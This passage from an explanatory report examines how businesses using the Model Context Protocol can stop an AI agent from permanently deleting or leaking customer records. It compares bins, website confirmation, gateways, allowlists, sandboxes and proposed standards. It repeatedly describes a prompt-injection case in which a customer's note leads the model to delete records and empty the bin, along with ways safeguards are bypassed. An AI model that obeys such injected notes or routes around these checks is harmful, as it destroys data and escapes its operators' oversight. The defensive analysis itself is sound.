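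In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote server would also scan calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access keys and block any it found, though users can usually override the block. This would stop an injected instruction from publishing a recognisable key, but it would probably miss a customer's address or a private business plan, because neither looks like a key.

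### Deletions that people can undo

Read-only access doesn't work when the manager needs to remove a duplicate record. The provider could instead make `delete_record` move the record to a bin and erase it after 30 days. This would protect against mistakes and attacks in every host, without an extra prompt.

The bin only works if the model cannot empty it. Otherwise, an attacker's note could tell the model to delete a record and then empty the bin. Tools that edit records need to keep earlier versions, because overwriting a customer's details can be as harmful as deleting them. Somebody also has to notice the loss in time, so the server could email the manager a daily list of deletions. This would work with any host.

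The provider has to pay for the storage and write the extra code. It also needs a separate procedure for customers with a legal right to have their data erased. A bin doesn't help with leaks, because nobody can recall a customer list once `send_email` has sent it.

### Asking the user through the host

MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user a question during a call by sending a short form, which the user can accept, decline or dismiss (Model Context Protocol, *Elicitation*, 2026). For `delete_record`, the form could show the customer's name and ask the manager to type it, which is harder to do out of habit than clicking "allow". A pre-ticked box would be a poor choice.

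Harness, a company that makes software for building and releasing programs, uses elicitation in its own server to ask for confirmation before the server creates, updates, deletes or executes anything. Harness' *Approvals and safety* says the server stops an operation when it cannot get confirmation, but the document's details show that in a host that does not support elicitation, the server blocks only deletions and lets the other three operations proceed without confirmation.

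Harness lists Cursor and Visual Studio Code as supporting elicitation, and Claude Desktop and Windsurf as not supporting it yet. The server would therefore ask the user about a request to overwrite something in Cursor, but not in Claude Desktop. Harness has made deletion safer in every host, but its other safeguards still depend on which host the customer uses. Whoever runs the server can also let it skip confirmation up to a chosen level of risk, and at the highest setting it deletes without asking.

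A host may also answer for the user. Visual Studio Code has an Autopilot mode that approves every tool and, according to its documentation, "responds automatically to questions that would otherwise block progress." The documentation does not specify whether this includes forms from servers. If it does, the records server could not distinguish Autopilot's answer from the manager's, because the host sends both. Asking for the customer's name would not help, because the model has already read it and could fill it in.

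The provider can avoid this problem by sending a link instead of a form. The link opens a page on the provider's own website, where the manager could sign in, check the customer's name and last order, and confirm the deletion. If the host reports that the manager accepted, that means only that the manager agreed to open the link. The server checks for itself whether the manager completed the page, so a host that accepted links automatically would not confirm the deletion.

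An agent that controls a browser might still press the button if the manager is already signed in there, so the page should require a fingerprint or a second login step. The manager has to leave the conversation for each deletion, and the provider has to build the page. If a host doesn't support links, the server should refuse the deletion. Host support may improve, because GitHub (2026) expects more remote servers to use elicitation now that the July revision has made it easier.

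### Gateways

An employer can apply the same rules to many servers by using a gateway, a program between the hosts and the servers. The host sends its call to the gateway, which passes it on or refuses it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers run their own checks at the gateway. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a published specification, covers limiting how often an agent can call tools, approving sensitive calls, and comparing each tool's current definition with a stored copy. The employer could block `delete_record` completely, allow one deletion an hour, or hold each deletion until a second person approves it.

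The July revision made gateways easier to build by putting the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the rest of the request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The name is enough for a gateway to refuse every call to `delete_record`, but the header does not show which record a call would delete. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* therefore recommends reading the full request before allowing a sensitive call.

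A gateway can also detect some dangerous combinations of calls that no single server could. If the records server and the mail server are both behind it, and it can link their calls to the same user, it could block emails to outside addresses after `list_records` has returned customers' details. However, it does not normally receive the manager's conversation with the model, so it may be unable to tell whether the manager or a customer's note prompted a deletion.

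Microsoft is adding a gateway to Windows. In May 2025, it planned to route all MCP traffic through this program on the user's computer and require users to approve each pairing of host and tool (Microsoft, 2025). By November, it described the gateway as handling traffic for servers listed in a Windows catalogue, checking permissions and logging every call (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft says the catalogue is still a prerelease product. Approving a pairing also protects less than approving each call, because a manager who has approved a host's use of `delete_record` may not be asked about the next deletion.

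Any host can bypass a gateway by connecting to the server directly. The manager only has to copy the records server's usual address into the host's settings. Employees may do this without meaning to break a rule, for example when they set up a new computer.

The firm therefore has to make direct connections fail. It could store the only credentials for the records account in the gateway, or ask the provider to accept requests only from the gateway. Blocking the server's address on the office network is weaker, because it doesn't cover a laptop at home or a host such as ChatGPT, which contacts remote servers from OpenAI's machines. The firm can also control the hosts' settings, but it has to configure each host separately. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* tells administrators to copy a list of approved servers into Claude's administration console so that Claude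 Code enforces the company's catalogue.

### Centrally managed lists of servers

GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes central lists of allowed and denied servers for Copilot. Administrators can identify a remote server by its address or a local one by its exact startup command. They can also use a server's name, but GitHub warns that this is not a security control because users can rename servers. Cline uses names to decide which local servers may connect, so a user could apparently connect an unapproved server by giving it an approved name.

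GitHub's lists apply in the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and Visual Studio Code. Administrators need a separate policy for Claude Code, which by default lets people connect any server. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes options ranging from a fixed set of servers to an allowed list that users can extend. The fixed set does not control the connectors that Claude's desktop app supplies to its own coding sessions, and administrators manage those connectors elsewhere. Some hosts have no central list. For the coding host Kilo, *Enterprise MCP Controls* only proposes one.

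An update can change what a list does. Before version 2.1.259 of Claude Code, administrators could use the allowed list to stop some servers in their own fixed set from loading. Since that update, most of those servers start without notice unless they are also on the denied list. An employer therefore has to check its policies after updates as well as when it first writes them.

These lists generally approve whole servers, so if the firm allows the records server, it allows `delete_record` along with `list_records`. The provider could solve this by offering a second address with only `list_records`, and the administrator could allow that address in every host that has a central list. The firm would still need to prevent people from using hosts without such a list.

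### Sandboxes

When the host provides the sandbox, protection varies between hosts, just as approval prompts do. Visual Studio Code's sandbox still restricts terminal commands after the user turns off every prompt, but it is still in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows.

An employer can get more consistent protection by running the whole host inside a container or virtual machine, a closed-off environment with its own limits. Huang and colleagues recommend this for hosts such as Cline and Gemini CLI, so that a successful injection cannot reach the user's other files. The same limits apply to local servers started inside the environment. Setting it up takes an administrator's time, and staff have to request access whenever a task needs another folder or website.

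A sandbox could stop a malicious local server from reading the manager's login keys, as long as nobody puts the keys inside the sandbox. It would not prevent the deletion of the customer's record, because that happens on the provider's machines.

### Common rules for every host

A small firm may have nobody to run a gateway or maintain lists. It would benefit more from a rule that every host followed, such as a binding minimum standard for approvals, which MCP lacks. Microsoft's plan to make users approve each pairing of host and tool would come closest, but it would apply only on Windows.

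MCP's maintainers already test whether software follows the protocol. Under MCP's *SDK Tiers*, an official development kit must pass all the applicable tests to reach the top tier and 80% to reach the second. The project released the tests in January 2026 and scheduled the first ratings for February. Anyone can run the tests on their own software, but the tiers apply only to kits, not hosts. A top-tier kit must support elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question, but a host built with that kit can still never show users the question.

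The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers now require tests for new protocol features that change observable behaviour, meaning behaviour that another program can detect, such as messages and error codes. What a host displays to its user is exempt. Failing to follow a recommendation, marked SHOULD in the specification, also produces only a warning, so a host that ignored MCP's recommendation on human approval would not fail a test for it.

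A laboratory could still test hosts directly, with a script in place of the model, but it would have to repeat the test whenever a maker changed its host's policy.

Huang and colleagues recommend that standards bodies certify hosts and require makers to publish their security features. The Agentic AI Foundation has launched the first official MCP certification, but it certifies people who understand the protocol, not hosts. Publishing features would take less work than certifying hosts. A maker could state whether its host supports elicitation or prompts users about unlabelled tools, and how long an approval lasts. Providers such as Harness could then adjust their servers without investigating each host themselves. Someone would have to check these statements, since app stores' privacy labels show how unreliable self-reporting can be.

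A shared policy format would save employers from writing the same rules several times. GitHub and Anthropic both call their lists `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`, while Cline uses a slightly different name and structure. Even Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop use incompatible formats for a setting they both call `managedMcpServers`.

Some products already apply machine-readable rules without the host's help. A message on an OpenID Foundation mailing list describes Intercept, a program that checks each tool call against a file of rules about tool names, inputs and running totals. The firm could use such a file to limit deletions to one a day. The rules work with any host whose calls pass through Intercept, but they are written in that product's own format.

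The most developed proposal for a common standard is for interceptors, checks that can inspect, block or change Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages. The MCP working group plans to standardise how these checks work and in what order they run. Kurt Degiorgio, an engineer at Bloomberg, supports the idea based on the company's experience in a regulated industry, and relates the design to existing features from AWS and OpenAI. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005*, a revised proposal replaced the original in April 2026. WorkOS reported in August that the proposal was still a draft, although some companies already had production systems based on it.

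The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security group calls interceptors the "primary enforcement point" for security decisions while tools are running. However, the interceptors group's charter excludes hosts' internal workings from its scope. A finished standard could help an employer use the same check in several places, but it would not by itself make ChatGPT or Cursor ask for confirmation before deleting a record.

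### One minimum for different kinds of host

One objection to a common rule is that hosts do different jobs. A coding agent working overnight cannot wait for someone to approve every file edit. A chat application usually has a person present, but that person may know little about the tools. A common rule could therefore be too strict for the coding agent to be useful or too loose to protect the chat application's users.

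Supporters of a common rule can reply that it only has to set a minimum. For example, it could forbid a host from permanently deleting data from a live system unless a person had approved that call or an administrator had authorised that tool in advance. The coding agent could still edit its own copy of a project all night, and the chat application could also ask before sending messages. Similarly, Harness already lets individual sessions make its thresholds stricter but not looser.

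This reply is convincing for a short list of serious actions, but the rule would be hard to apply to all tools. Hosts would need to know which tools delete data, and providers often omit the labels that identify them. If hosts treated every unlabelled tool as destructive, users would see many needless prompts, as Yao and colleagues calculated. Administrators could also undermine the rule by authorising every tool at once, which GitHub's sample settings for its cloud agent already make easy.

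### Which measures would have saved the record

Suppose the manager has connected the records server to ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and Copilot cloud agent, and a customer's note leads the model to request `delete_record` on someone else's record. The table shows whether each measure would prevent permanent loss of that record in all three hosts.

| Measure | Would it prevent the loss in every host? |
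|---|---|
| Account without the right to delete | Yes, if every host uses such an account and the server checks its rights |
| Read-only mode | Yes, if the manager turns it on for every connection |
| Recoverable deletion | Yes, if someone notices before the record is erased |
| Form shown by the host | No, because a host might answer automatically |
| Confirmation on the provider's website | Yes, if the server refuses without it, the agent cannot complete it and the manager spots the wrong name |
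| Gateway that blocks `delete_record` | Yes, if direct connections fail |
| List of permitted servers | No, unless the firm allows only a read-only address and every host enforces the list |
| Sandbox around the host | No, because the record is on a remote server |
| Common minimum approval rule | No such rule exists; it would help only if hosts followed it and people noticed the wrong customer |

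The simplest choice for a small firm is an account without permission to delete, if the provider offers one. The manager could still use any host to find duplicates, then remove them by hand in the database. This takes a little longer but requires no gateway or knowledge of the hosts' approval settings.

If the manager wants the model to delete records too, the provider could keep deleted records in a bin for 30 days and require confirmation on its own website. A deletion requested in ChatGPT or Visual Studio Code would go ahead only after the manager had checked the customer's name. In Copilot cloud agent, where there may be nobody to confirm it, the deletion would fail.
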